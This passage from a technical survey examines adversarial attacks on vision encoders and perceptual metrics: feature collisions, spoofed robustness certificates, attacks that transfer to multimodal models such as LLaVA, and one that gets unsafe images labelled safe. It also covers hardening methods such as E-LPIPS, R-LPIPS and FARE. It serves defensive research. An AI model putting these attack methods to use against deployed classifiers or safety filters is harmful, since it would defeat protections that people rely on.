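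The same experiment shows that DreamSim's features, scaled to length one, have a Lipschitz constant of at least 1.1, because at least one photograph's features must have moved by the average distance or more. The true constant may be far higher. Two vectors of length one are never more than 2 apart, so the features can't keep moving at their initial rate as the perturbation grows, and the slope could be steeper for a much smaller perturbation.

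### Larger networks and more training data

Later encoders are larger and were trained on more images, but no measurement so far shows that this has made their features stable. The clearest evidence concerns DINOv2, the successor to DINO. In *Robustness Tokens*, Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025) attacked all four sizes of DINOv2 on ImageNet, minimizing the cosine similarity between the features of a photograph and those of its perturbed copy. They let each pixel value change by up to 8/255 and rounded the results to valid image files. The average error was at most 1% of the brightness range, which on a 224 by 224 image is an l2 size of at most about 3.9.

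The table gives the similarity after the attack and the corresponding Euclidean distance. The accuracies are for a linear classifier on the same features, first without an attack and then under a separate attack meant to make it predict a wrong label.

| DINOv2 size | Parameters | Similarity | Distance | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | 0.09 | 1.35 | 80.0% | 0.0% |
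| Base | 85 million | 0.05 | 1.38 | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| Large | 303 million | 0.06 | 1.37 | 85.5% | 0.3% |
| Giant | 1,136 million | 0.12 | 1.33 | 85.2% | 0.3% |

The features of a network 54 times as large thus moved almost as far as those of the smallest one. Four other versions, which have extra "register" tokens that clean up the attention maps, ended at similarities between 0.01 and 0.08. In every case the attacked features were nearly at right angles to the original ones. The perturbations were larger than those in the DreamSim experiment, which had an l2 size of 1, so the results don't show whether DINOv2 is more or less sensitive than DreamSim.

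*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) compares three sizes of DINOv2 at detecting defects in product photographs and suggests that larger networks may even be more sensitive, amplifying small image changes into larger feature changes. But it infers this from how well a defended detector worked under attack. Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy measured the features themselves and found no steady trend with size.

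CLIP encoders gave similar results. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* reports that an untuned CLIP with the larger ViT-L/14 network scored 0.0% on NIGHTS under l-infinity perturbations of size 4/255, as did three smaller encoders of different designs trained on LAION-2B, a very large public collection of captioned images. Because all four scored zero, we can't tell which encoder's features moved least. Smaller perturbations might reveal a difference, as they did for the tuned CLIP and OpenCLIP.

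In one small test, DINOv2 did not share DINO's robustness advantage over CLIP. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) compares five encoders on 15 pairs of original and perturbed images. DINOv2's features moved the most, by a mean cosine distance of 0.13 to 0.18 per image patch, while those of a CLIP encoder with 32-pixel patches moved by about 0.05. All five encoders received the same perturbations, so the test doesn't measure how far an attack designed for each encoder could move its features.

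Varied training data seems to help encoders cope with changes that weren't designed to cause errors. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) finds that SigLIP2, a recent encoder trained on images and text, handles unusual photographs and misleading text better than CLIP in nearly all of its tests, and suggests more varied training data as the reason. This is little evidence of robustness to adversarial perturbations. The small DINOv2 in *Beyond Classification* (2025) withstood blurring, JPEG compression and the removal of colour, yet a plain gradient attack ruined its performance. An accidental change to an image's 150,528 values rarely points in the few directions that the features amplify most, whereas an attack searches for those directions.

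*Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (2026) reports targeted attacks on six encoders, including SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP2. These attacks push an image's features towards a chosen target. SigLIP's features ended up the least similar to the target, but this is not clear evidence of resistance. On a second measure, the evidence of the target in the attacked image, SigLIP scored between 0.08 and 0.35, in the range of undefended CLIP. Four hardened CLIP encoders scored between 3.3 and 5.0 at the largest perturbation. The two measures did not rise and fall together across encoders, and the paper warns against ranking encoders by similarity to the target alone. None of these papers reports how far a worst-case perturbation can move SigLIP2's features.

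### Encoders inside multimodal models

Models that answer questions about images often take their features from one of these encoders, as LLaVA does when it passes CLIP features to a language model. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) attacks LLaVA-1.5 with several different encoders. In the most vulnerable version, almost certainly the one with the original CLIP, the average captioning score fell from 100.3 to 9.6 at 4/255, and the score on questions about images fell from 54.6% to 14.0%. With another encoder in the same model, the captioning score under attack was 55.0, so much of the weakness comes from the encoder. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) also reports that LLaVA with its original CLIP encoder fails almost completely at 8/255.

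*VEAttack* (2025) perturbs images using only the vision encoder, without the language model, and the perturbations also work on models with other encoders, such as miniGPT4 and mPLUG-Owl2. Perturbations computed on a hardened version of CLIP lowered the performance of miniGPT4 by 90.8% and that of mPLUG-Owl2 by 33.5%. Replacing a sensitive encoder is difficult once a model depends on it. In PaliGemma, for example, which pairs a fixed SigLIP encoder with a language model, adversarially training the encoder would mean retraining the whole model (*Dithering Defense*, 2026).

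## Images given another image's features, and certificates for the wrong class

The attack on DreamSim moved a photograph's features as far as possible in any direction. An attacker can also move them toward the features of a chosen image. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) made barely visible changes to photographs that gave them nearly the same features as unrelated photographs. Two images that look different to people but have nearly the same features are called a feature collision. In a classifier with feature-space certificates, a collision can give the altered photograph the unrelated photograph's label, along with a valid certificate of large radius.

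### Copying another photograph's features

The method starts from a source image $s$, such as a goldfinch, and a guide image $g$, such as a car. It searches for a new image $\alpha$ that stays close to the goldfinch in pixels and gets as close as possible to the car in features:

$$\min_\alpha\ \|\phi_k(\alpha)-\phi_k(g)\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\alpha-s\|_\infty\le\delta .$$

Here $\phi_k$ is the output of layer $k$, and $\delta$ limits the change to any single pixel value. The search does not use class labels.

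Sabour and colleagues mostly attacked CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. Their main target was FC7, a late layer that outputs 4,096 numbers for the whole image. They also tried the last pooling layer and two convolutional layers nearer the input. The FC7 tests covered more than 20,000 image pairs but used only 20 source images. With changes of up to 10 brightness levels, the researchers saw almost no distortion and no trace of the guide, but they did not test this with participants.

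The table gives the average distance from the changed image's features to the guide's, as a share of the distance from the source's features to the guide's.

| Layer | 5 levels | 10 levels | 15 levels | 25 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second convolutional layer | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| FC7 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| FC7, orthogonal random weights | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| FC7, ordinary random weights | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

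At 10 levels, changing the source image reduces the distance between its FC7 features and the guide's to 12% of the original distance. By the triangle inequality, its features have moved at least 88% of the distance between the features of the two unrelated photographs.

Changed images usually received the guide's label as well as its features. In a test on 100 random pairs at 10 levels, CaffeNet never gave the changed image the source's label and gave it the guide's label in 95 cases. The other networks gave it the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases. Changed images made for one network were misclassified by another 54% of the time on average, but usually with a third label, so copying a particular image's features requires access to the network under attack.

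The last two rows of the table are for untrained networks. The attack works on them too, so Sabour and colleagues suggest that the network's structure may be partly responsible. The problem is also older than deep networks. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) reports that Tatu and colleagues could make any two images nearly identical in SIFT, a hand-designed set of image features.

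The attack did not always succeed. On some handwritten digits and low-resolution images, Sabour and colleagues had to allow changes so large that traces of the guide became visible. It also often failed at FC7 in a CaffeNet retrained to recognise photographic styles.

The second convolutional layer was much harder to match than FC7. LPIPS compares activations at all five convolutional layers of AlexNet, so a close collision in LPIPS distance is probably harder to produce than one in the final vector of an encoder such as CLIP or DINO. Sabour and colleagues did not test LPIPS, CLIP or DINO.

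### A valid certificate for the wrong label

Suppose the car photograph has a certified feature radius of $r$, and the changed goldfinch's features are at a distance $t<r$ from the car's. The ball of radius $r-t$ around the changed goldfinch's features lies entirely inside the car's certified ball. The changed goldfinch therefore gets the label "car" with a certified radius of at least

$$r-t .$$

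A rough estimate of the size comes from a nearest-prototype classifier with one prototype at the goldfinch's features and one at the car's, a distance $D$ apart. The boundary is halfway between them, so the car's radius is $0.5D$. With the average FC7 match at 10 levels, $t$ is $0.12D$, so the changed goldfinch has a radius of at least $0.38D$, about three quarters of the car's. At 5 levels, its radius is at least $0.18D$.

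A classifier with a thousand classes would usually have a boundary nearer than halfway. Sabour and colleagues did not compute any certificates, but they found that the changed image was usually much closer to its guide than other images of the guide's class were to their own nearest neighbours. A changed image that close should have almost the same radius as its guide.

The proof is correct, because every feature vector in the ball gets the label "car". It also doesn't contradict the certificate for the original goldfinch image, which covers a different ball.

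A perturbation that only moves the features out of the goldfinch's ball removes the user's guarantee but does not necessarily give a false assurance. If an attacker only wants a wrong label and stops just past the boundary, the new certificate has a small radius, and a user who requires a minimum radius will reject the image. An image with copied features can have a radius large enough to be accepted.

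Checking for unusual features would probably not detect the changed image either. Sabour and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the guide image's neighbours in feature space, and the changed images fitted it about as well as natural images did. Images attacked only to get a wrong label fitted the distribution around their nearest neighbour poorly.

### Spoofed certificates in pixel space

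Attackers can also obtain certificates for wrong labels from classifiers certified in pixel space, an attack called certificate spoofing. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) searched for natural-looking images that get a wrong label and a large certified radius. The changes to the images are smooth, so they can have a large l2 norm without being conspicuous.

The table gives the average certified l2 radius under randomized smoothing at several noise levels σ.

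| Dataset | σ | Unmodified images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues say that the attacked images have larger radii on average, but on ImageNet this is true only at the lowest noise level. They tried only ten target classes per ImageNet image, so trying more might have found larger radii.

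They also attacked CROWN-IBP, which certifies CIFAR-10 images by calculating how far a pixel change can move the output of each layer. At an l-infinity size of 8/255, the larger networks classified about 29% of natural images correctly with a certificate, and gave about 33% of the attacked images a wrong label with a certificate.

Spoofing a pixel-space certificate has a minimum cost. If the original image has a certified radius $r$ and the attacked image has a certified radius $r'$ for another label, the two balls cannot overlap, because no image in an overlap could have both labels. The attacker must therefore change the pixels by at least

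$$\|x'-x\|_2\ge r+r' .$$

If an image has a certified radius of $r = 0.47$ and an attacked version has a certified radius of $r' = 0.65$ for a different class, the two are at least $r + r' = 1.12$ apart. When the radii are certified in feature space, this bound applies to the distance between the images' features. The attacker's pixel change must then be at least $(r+r')/L$, where $L$ is the feature extractor's Lipschitz constant. This guarantees almost nothing for an ordinary encoder with no known small bound on $L$.

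Even in pixel space, the smallest change needed is often too small to see. Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, spoofed randomized smoothing on ImageNet with smaller and less visible changes than Ghiasi's team had used. Their limits on the l2 size of the change ranged from 2 to 10. Even a change of size 10, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, alters each value by less than 7 brightness levels.

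Vo and colleagues report that the spoofed radius was often comparable to or larger than the original image's. The attacker could also choose which wrong label the image received, though this was harder. DensePure, which removes noise from the image with a diffusion model before classifying it, resisted the attack best of the three defences they tested.

### What a certificate reveals about the image received

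Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. They point out that a certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest image with a different label, although researchers often describe it as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If someone has already attacked the image, the nearest image with a different label may be one that the classifier gets right.

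They give the example of a classifier that returns the same label for every image with probability 0.75. With σ = 0.5, randomized smoothing certifies a radius of about 0.34 at every image, although the label is usually wrong. They conclude that a certificate alone gives no information about whether an image has been attacked.

That conclusion is too strong when the attacker has a known limit. Suppose the attacker can change an image by at most 0.5 in l2 norm, and the received image has a certified pixel radius of 0.64. The original image then lies inside the certified ball, so the classifier gives both images the same label. That label may still be wrong, but the attack didn't cause the error.

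The same reasoning fails for a feature radius of 0.64 unless the user knows that $0.5L$ is less than 0.64. Converting between two pixel norms is much easier because it requires no knowledge of the network. Cullen and colleagues give a formula that depends only on the number of pixel values. For a 224 by 224 colour image, an l2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an l-infinity radius of 0.5/388, which is only about a third of one brightness level.

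Certificates can also help an attacker, since they show where not to look for adversarial examples. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) reports an attack that uses this information. The attack found size-minimising adversarial examples 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median perturbation size by more than 10%. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

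A certificate does not guarantee that the label is correct, and both Ghiasi et al. and Vo et al. accept that the certificates they spoofed remain true. Certified accuracy excludes wrongly classified images, but researchers can calculate it only because they know the correct labels of the test images. A user who receives a new photograph doesn't know its correct label, so they can't make the same check.

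Cullen and colleagues also consider the replies that partial protection is better than none and that certificates are currently meant for technical users who understand their limits. They answer that the word "guarantee" may lead people to neglect other safeguards. This is plausible, but they present no study of how users interpret certificates, and they call for research on the question.

The reply about correctness is mathematically right, but it doesn't justify the common practice of treating a large radius as a sign that the label can be trusted. When the radius is measured in feature space, a barely visible change to the image may be enough to give a wrong label a large radius.

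### Features that ignore a change of class

The collisions so far began with a small pixel change. Features can also stay the same while a large change turns the image into something else. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* shows this with an invertible network, which converts an image's pixel values into a list of equally many numbers and can convert any such list back into an image. On ImageNet, 1,000 of these numbers are the class scores, and the classifier does not use the rest.

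The researchers combined the scores of one image with the ignored numbers of another and ran the network backwards. With a goldfinch's scores and a pineapple's ignored numbers, the resulting image would look like the pineapple but have exactly the goldfinch's scores. Poor accuracy doesn't explain this, since the network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, between those of the standard networks VGG19 (28.7%) and ResNet18 (30.4%). A gradient search similar to Sabour and colleagues' produced nearly the same effect on ResNet152, which isn't invertible.

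The collisions are exact only in the class scores. An invertible network's complete output has no collisions, because each output corresponds to a single image. A feature extractor that outputs several thousand numbers may keep much of the information that the scores discard, so the experiment does not show how often exact collisions occur in its features.

Ordinary training does little to make a network keep all the information that matters to people. In one test, researchers added a single pixel to each MNIST digit, and the pixel's position revealed the digit's class. A standard network made no errors on the training set. When the researchers removed the pixel from the test images, the digits looked almost unchanged, but the network's error rate was 73.8% because it had learned to rely on the pixel and largely ignore the digit.

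An invertible network had an error rate of 57.1% in the same test. The error rate fell to 34.7% after the researchers trained the network with an added penalty for any information about the class in the numbers the classifier ignores. This penalty can be used only if those numbers can be inspected.

Vision scientists call such images metamers. *MAME* defines metamers as inputs that differ physically but that a system, human or artificial, processes as equivalent. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, used them to compare artificial and biological networks in vision and hearing, and found that the two are insensitive to different changes in their input. A network's metamers therefore need not be metamers for people, and a perceptual metric computed from a network can give a distance near zero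 to two images that people easily tell apart.

### When a wider radius covers the wrong images

Let $h(x)$ be the feature distance from an image $x$ to the nearest image that people would label differently. If the certified radius $r$ is larger than $h(x)$, the certified ball contains an image of another class. The certificate guarantees that the classifier gives this image the same label as $x$, so at least one of the two labels is wrong. Increasing $r$ keeps all such images in the ball and may add more.

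In Sabour and colleagues' collisions, the changed goldfinch still looks like a goldfinch, but its features are on average $0.12D$ from the car's, so $h$ for the car is at most $0.12D$. In the example with two prototypes, the car's certificate has a radius of $0.5D$, so it covers the changed goldfinch. The changed goldfinch is therefore an example of both excess sensitivity, relative to the original goldfinch, and excess invariance, relative to the car.

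Limiting the extractor's sensitivity rules out this collision if the goldfinch and the car are far enough apart in feature space. A pixel change of l2 size $e$ can move the goldfinch's features by at most $Le$, so they cannot enter the car's ball when

$$D>Le+r .$$

This condition doesn't rule out an image that looks like a pineapple but has a goldfinch's features, because the pixel difference between it and the goldfinch image may be large.

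Making a network robust to small changes can worsen this second problem. Jacobsen (2019) reports in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that classifiers trained to resist small pixel changes were more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that alter the true class but not the prediction. The certified MNIST classifier that Tramèr and colleagues attacked had the same weakness.

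Tramèr and colleagues attribute excessive invariance to patterns in standard datasets that predict the label but are too robust, because they survive changes large enough to alter what people see. A classifier that relies on such a pattern can have high test accuracy and large certified radii, so neither its accuracy nor its certified accuracy reveals the fault.

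## Metrics hardened by training or averaging

Researchers have tried to make perceptual metrics less sensitive by averaging distances over many altered copies of the images, or by training on attacked images. Both approaches make known attacks less effective, but neither provides a proof of robustness.

### Averaging over random transformations

Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, apply the same random transformation $T$ to both images, compute LPIPS, and average over all transformations:

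$$d_{\text{E}}(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_T\bigl[d_{\text{LPIPS}}(T(x),T(y))\bigr].$$

Each transformation shifts the images by up to seven pixels, darkens each colour channel by a random factor, and may mirror the images, swap their axes, exchange their colour channels or shrink them. The shifts, mirrorings, axis swaps and channel exchanges alone allow 3,072 combinations.

To increase this distance, an attacker needs a perturbation that works on average over the transformations. A pattern of tiny changes that strongly activates a network's filters in one position may have little effect once the image is shifted or mirrored. Suppose a perturbation moves the LPIPS features by 1 under one transformation in ten and by 0.1 under the rest. The average squared movement is 0.109, so the distance is about 0.33.

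The attacker can still search for a perturbation that works under most transformations by drawing a new transformation at every step and following its gradient. Other researchers had used this method, Expectation over Transformation, to break classifiers defended by random transformations, so Kettunen and colleagues used it against their own metric.

E-LPIPS also changes the network in three ways. It compares activations at every convolutional layer as well as the input colours, replaces max pooling with average pooling, and randomly switches off 1% of the activations at each evaluation. One evaluation takes about 10% longer than LPIPS with the VGG network, but a precise distance requires averaging at least 300 evaluations.

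The square root of E-LPIPS is still a Euclidean distance, between very long vectors that each contain one image's features under every transformation. A feature-space certificate could use a ball around such a vector. But the random darkening allows infinitely many transformations, so a user would have to estimate distances by sampling.

### Direct and transferred attacks on E-LPIPS

Kettunen and colleagues tested both faults of a perceptual metric on 30 photographs. To test for excess invariance, they changed each photograph towards an unrelated one while keeping its distance from the original, as measured by the metric, no larger than that of a slightly noisy copy. In pixel l2 distance, the attack could move the photograph 16.2 times as far as the noise had with LPIPS-VGG, but only 3.0 times as far with E-LPIPS.

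Adding the protections one at a time showed how much each step contributed. Comparing all layers and using average pooling reduced the figure from 16.3 to 14.5. Shifts, rotations and axis swaps then brought it to 10.8, colour changes to 6.3, shrinking to 4.6, and dropout to 3.0.

To test for excess sensitivity, the E-LPIPS paper searched a small l2 ball around each original image for the image with the largest measured distance from it. Under LPIPS-VGG, that distance reached 3.12 times the mean distance between different photographs in the set, compared with 0.63 times under E-LPIPS. The paper also reports that the changes found against E-LPIPS were easier to see.

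The improvement is large, but 0.63 is still high for a certificate. Both metrics use squared distances, so the features moved by roughly $\sqrt{0.63}$, or 0.79, of the typical distance between unrelated photographs. If a nearest-prototype classifier's prototypes are that typical distance apart, the boundary is only 0.5 of that distance from either one.

A local measurement also showed that E-LPIPS is less sensitive. For a very small pixel change $v$,

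$$d(x,x+v)\approx\tfrac12 v^\top Hv,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Its largest eigenvalue gives the worst direction, and its mean eigenvalue gives a random direction. The largest was 4,540 times the mean for LPIPS and 375 times the mean for E-LPIPS. After taking square roots, the worst small change moves LPIPS features about 67 times as far as random noise of the same size, and E-LPIPS features about 19 times as far.

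Kettunen and colleagues suggest that averaging works better for metrics than for classifiers because an attacker has to alter all of a metric's features but only a classifier's output. This reasoning fits the first attack, which keeps the distance small while the image changes, better than the second, which makes the distance large. Keeping the distance small requires every feature to stay close to its original value, whereas changing a few features a lot is enough to make it large. Kettunen and colleagues claim no theoretical guarantee.

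Ghildyal and Liu later included E-LPIPS in their benchmark of transferred attacks. The strongest attack, which combined warping with 20 PGD steps, flipped 33% of E-LPIPS's rankings and 43% of those of LPIPS-VGG, which uses the same type of network. The PGD steps alone flipped 26% for E-LPIPS and 35% for LPIPS-VGG. Warping alone flipped more rankings for E-LPIPS (21%) than for LPIPS-VGG (6%). This may be because a smooth warp survives shifting and shrinking better than fine noise does, but the benchmark does not test this.

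These rates say little about E-LPIPS's worst case, because Ghildyal and Liu computed the changes against LPIPS-AlexNet and did not attack E-LPIPS directly.

Averaging did not reduce agreement with people. On Zhang and colleagues' triplets, E-LPIPS had a 2AFC score of 69.2%, compared with 68.7% for LPIPS with VGG and 70.1% for LPIPS with a third network, SqueezeNet.

### Training the channel weights on attacked images

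The team that later attacked DreamSim and built LipSim first tried adversarial training. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) retrain LPIPS on triplets in which an attacker has perturbed one of the distorted versions:

$$\min_{\theta,w}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\ \ell\bigl[g_\theta\bigl(d_w(x,x_0+\delta),\,d_w(x,x_1)\bigr),\,h\bigr].$$

Here $x$ is the original, $x_0$ and $x_1$ are its distorted versions, and $h$ records the human choice. A small network $g_\theta$ predicts that choice from the two distances, and $\ell$ measures its error. Training adjusts $g_\theta$ and the channel weights $w$ but leaves AlexNet unchanged. R-LPIPS can therefore give less weight to sensitive channels, but a perturbation still changes the activations in those channels as much as before.

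The table gives 2AFC scores in per cent for the version trained on l-infinity attacks. The attacked scores use PGD perturbations of $x_0$ up to 8/255, and the last row is the unweighted average of the six categories.

| Distortion | LPIPS | R-LPIPS | LPIPS, attacked | R-LPIPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 74.6 | 70.9 | 64.2 | 66.3 |
| Neural-network artefacts | 83.5 | 83.0 | 70.0 | 75.2 |
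| Super-resolution | 71.4 | 71.8 | 58.9 | 63.3 |
| Deblurring | 60.9 | 60.8 | 53.7 | 54.9 |
| Colourisation | 65.5 | 65.6 | 58.7 | 58.0 |
| Frame interpolation | 63.0 | 63.3 | 54.0 | 56.6 |
| Average | 69.8 | 69.2 | 59.9 | 62.4 |

Training raised the average score under attack by 2.4 points but lowered the average score without an attack by 0.6 points, a drop that came mostly from the traditional distortions. A second version, trained on l2 attacks, averaged 69.8% without an attack but only 61.3% under the same l-infinity attack.

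The attack in this test was probably weak, since it left ordinary LPIPS with a score of 59.9%, still better than guessing. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues later ran an independent test with a stronger attack in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. They used 100 steps of APGD against several metrics, with changes of up to 4/255, half the limit in the original test. On Zhang's triplets, the undefended CLIP, DINO and DreamSim metrics scored 0.1% or less. On the NIGHTS triplets, the score of R-LPIPS fell from 71.6% to 16.2%.

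Ghazanfari and colleagues also measured how far a perturbation can move the features from their original position, which a certificate's user needs to know. They maximised this movement on photographs from a 100-class subset of ImageNet, changing each pixel value by at most 0.05. Nearly every perturbed photograph had an LPIPS distance above 0.5 from its original. When they repeated the attack on R-LPIPS, the distances stayed far below 0.5.

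The comparison with 0.5 is unreliable because R-LPIPS has different weights, so its distances may be on a different scale. If training only shrank the weights, the attack would seem to move the features less, but a classifier's certified radii would shrink in proportion.

A difference in scale could also explain another result in the paper. When Ghazanfari and colleagues used LPA to attack one of Laidlaw and colleagues' perceptually trained classifiers, replacing the LPIPS bound of 0.5 with an R-LPIPS bound of 0.5 lowered accuracy from 9.8% to 0.2%. They conclude that R-LPIPS makes stronger attacks possible. But if R-LPIPS distances are generally smaller, the same bound allows larger changes. The researchers describe those changes as invisible but did not test this with participants.

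### Fine-tuning CLIP and DINO to keep their features stable

Croce and colleagues retrained the encoder itself, using two existing methods. One, called FARE, needs no labels. It starts with a copy $\phi$ of the original encoder $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ and trains the copy to minimise

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\|_2^2 .$$

The new encoder has to give a perturbed goldfinch photograph nearly the same features as the old encoder gave the unperturbed one. The other method, TeCoA, uses labels to train the encoder to match a perturbed photograph to the text of its correct class name.

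The FARE loss is closely related to the movement that matters for certificates. Let $\eta^2$ be its true value for one photograph. Since $\delta=0$ is among the allowed perturbations, the new features of the unperturbed photograph are also within $\eta$ of the old ones. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|_2\le 2\eta$$

for every allowed $\delta$. If anyone could calculate $\eta$, this would be a certificate for the extractor. But training uses an attack to estimate the maximum, and an attack can only show that $\eta$ is at least a certain size.

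Croce and colleagues fine-tuned several encoders for two passes over ImageNet with perturbations of up to 4/255. They then attacked the reference image in each triplet. The table gives 2AFC scores in per cent for one CLIP encoder (built on the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B) and DINO. None of these versions had been tuned on human judgments.

| Encoder | Fine-tuning | NIGHTS | l-infinity 4/255 | l2 3 | Zhang's triplets | l-infinity 4/255 |
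|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 87.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 68.2 | 0.0 |
| CLIP | FARE | 90.6 | 74.3 | 66.1 | 74.0 | 19.0 |
| CLIP | TeCoA | 92.3 | 81.9 | 78.5 | 74.1 | 26.8 |
| DINO | None | 90.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 71.5 | 0.1 |
| DINO | FARE | 90.9 | 72.2 | 73.2 | 74.4 | 23.7 |

The l2 attacks are a useful check because the encoders were trained only on l-infinity perturbations. Robust scores are much lower on Zhang's triplets, so robustness on NIGHTS does not carry over to every comparison. Two distorted copies of one patch are often closer in feature space than two different NIGHTS pictures, so a smaller movement may reverse the choice.

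The researchers tried to break the FARE version of CLIP with stronger attacks. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 left its l-infinity score on NIGHTS at 74.3% and lowered its l2 score from 66.1% to 65.6%. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, found no further errors in 5,000 queries. These results make it unlikely that the original attack simply failed, but all the tests come from the team that trained the encoder.

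They also tested a classifier that resembles Voráček and Hein's. It sorts pictures into safe, unsafe and borderline by the label of the most similar stored picture. The attacker doesn't know the stored pictures, so it pushes an unsafe picture's features towards those of 16 other pictures that are safe, with changes of up to 8/255. With the original CLIP, the classifier labelled 91.6% of unsafe pictures correctly before the attack and 4.2% after it. With the FARE version, it labelled 92.2% correctly before and 75.0% after, though the attacker still got 18.6% of unsafe pictures labelled as safe.

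### Whether robustness improves agreement with people

Adversarial training usually lowers a model's accuracy on unattacked images, but it made all four CLIP encoders that Croce and colleagues tested agree with people more often, by 3.4 to 7.4 points on NIGHTS and 5.0 to 8.4 points on Zhang's triplets. DINO improved by 0.7 points on NIGHTS and 2.9 points on the triplets. The researchers suggest that the training suppresses features that mean nothing to people and strengthens those related to shape and content.

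The extra training on ImageNet might explain some of TeCoA's gain, because that training uses class labels, but FARE's gain must come from the perturbations. Without them, FARE's copied encoder would already match the original, and training would not change it.

Robust training loses much of its advantage on NIGHTS once the encoders are tuned on human judgments. The ConvNeXt encoder scored 95.4% without robust training, 95.3% with FARE and 95.0% with TeCoA. Robust training still helped on Zhang's triplets, where the same three versions scored 71.2%, 74.9% and 74.7%. The best tuned robust encoder scored 95.7% on NIGHTS, slightly below DreamSim's 96.2%, but DreamSim scored less than 1% under the same attacks.

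The improvement doesn't extend to classification. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) reports that CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.1% to 74.4% with FARE and to 64.6% with TeCoA. This may be because choosing the more similar of two pictures requires less detail than naming an object, so an encoder can lose some without choosing worse. Croce and colleagues leave the difference between the two tasks as an open question.

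Other hardened metrics showed no comparable gain. E-LPIPS stayed level, R-LPIPS lost 0.6 points and the adversarially trained BiRQA lost 1.2. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) builds a newer metric from several layers of a robust network and claims that distances in robust feature spaces correlate more strongly with human judgments. It cites E-LPIPS in support, but averaging neither improved nor hurt the E-LPIPS scores.

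Agreeing with people on similarity is also different from agreeing with them on what an image shows. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two classifiers' labels. Each of the study's four classifiers matched their choices in 48.6% to 51.3% of cases, while the majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice in at least 85% of cases.

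The average over all four classifiers had to be 50%, because the two classifiers always disagreed and exactly one of them matched each answer. This makes the individual figures near 50% less striking. Still, a classifier with human-like category boundaries could have scored about 86%, and none came close. Seventeen other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures matched people in 67.3% of cases on average, while two participants agreed with each other in 81.3%. Reznik and colleagues found no sign that the more robust of these classifiers matched people better.

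The experiment included no ordinary classifiers for comparison, so this result neither contradicts the gains on NIGHTS nor shows that adversarial training harms agreement. Its pictures were also far from the small neighbourhoods around photographs that adversarial training covers. A feature-space ball can contain such distant pictures, so a higher 2AFC score is weak evidence that everything in the ball should have the same label.

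Two other comparisons found little general improvement. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) finds signs of alignment with human perception in the most robust networks, but only for some classes. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compares nine adversarially trained networks with recordings from two visual areas of the macaque brain. The networks resembled one another but were no more similar to the brain than ordinary networks were.

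### Why an observed shift is not a bound

If an attack moves an image's features by a distance $m$ smaller than their certified radius $r$, a different perturbation of the same size might still move them out of the certified ball.

For example, the goldfinch's features have a certified radius of 0.4, and an attack moves them by 0.6 under the original encoder. Suppose that after fine-tuning, the same attack moves them by only 0.2 and the radius is still 0.4. The most that any allowed pixel change could move them might be 0.2 or 0.5. A proof therefore can't use 0.2 as the bound, and the user still has no certificate for pixel changes.

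An observed shift can still help compare encoders if the comparison accounts for scale. The relevant quantity is $m/r$, where the radius must come from a classifier built on the hardened features. FARE limits the scale problem by training the new encoder to reproduce the old features. R-LPIPS does not constrain its weights in this way.

Croce and colleagues attacked photographs of landmarks to move the normalised features as far as possible. They report how well the encoders could then find other pictures of the same landmark, but not how far the features moved. The distance can't be worked out from their 2AFC scores either, because features can move a long way without changing which image the metric picks.

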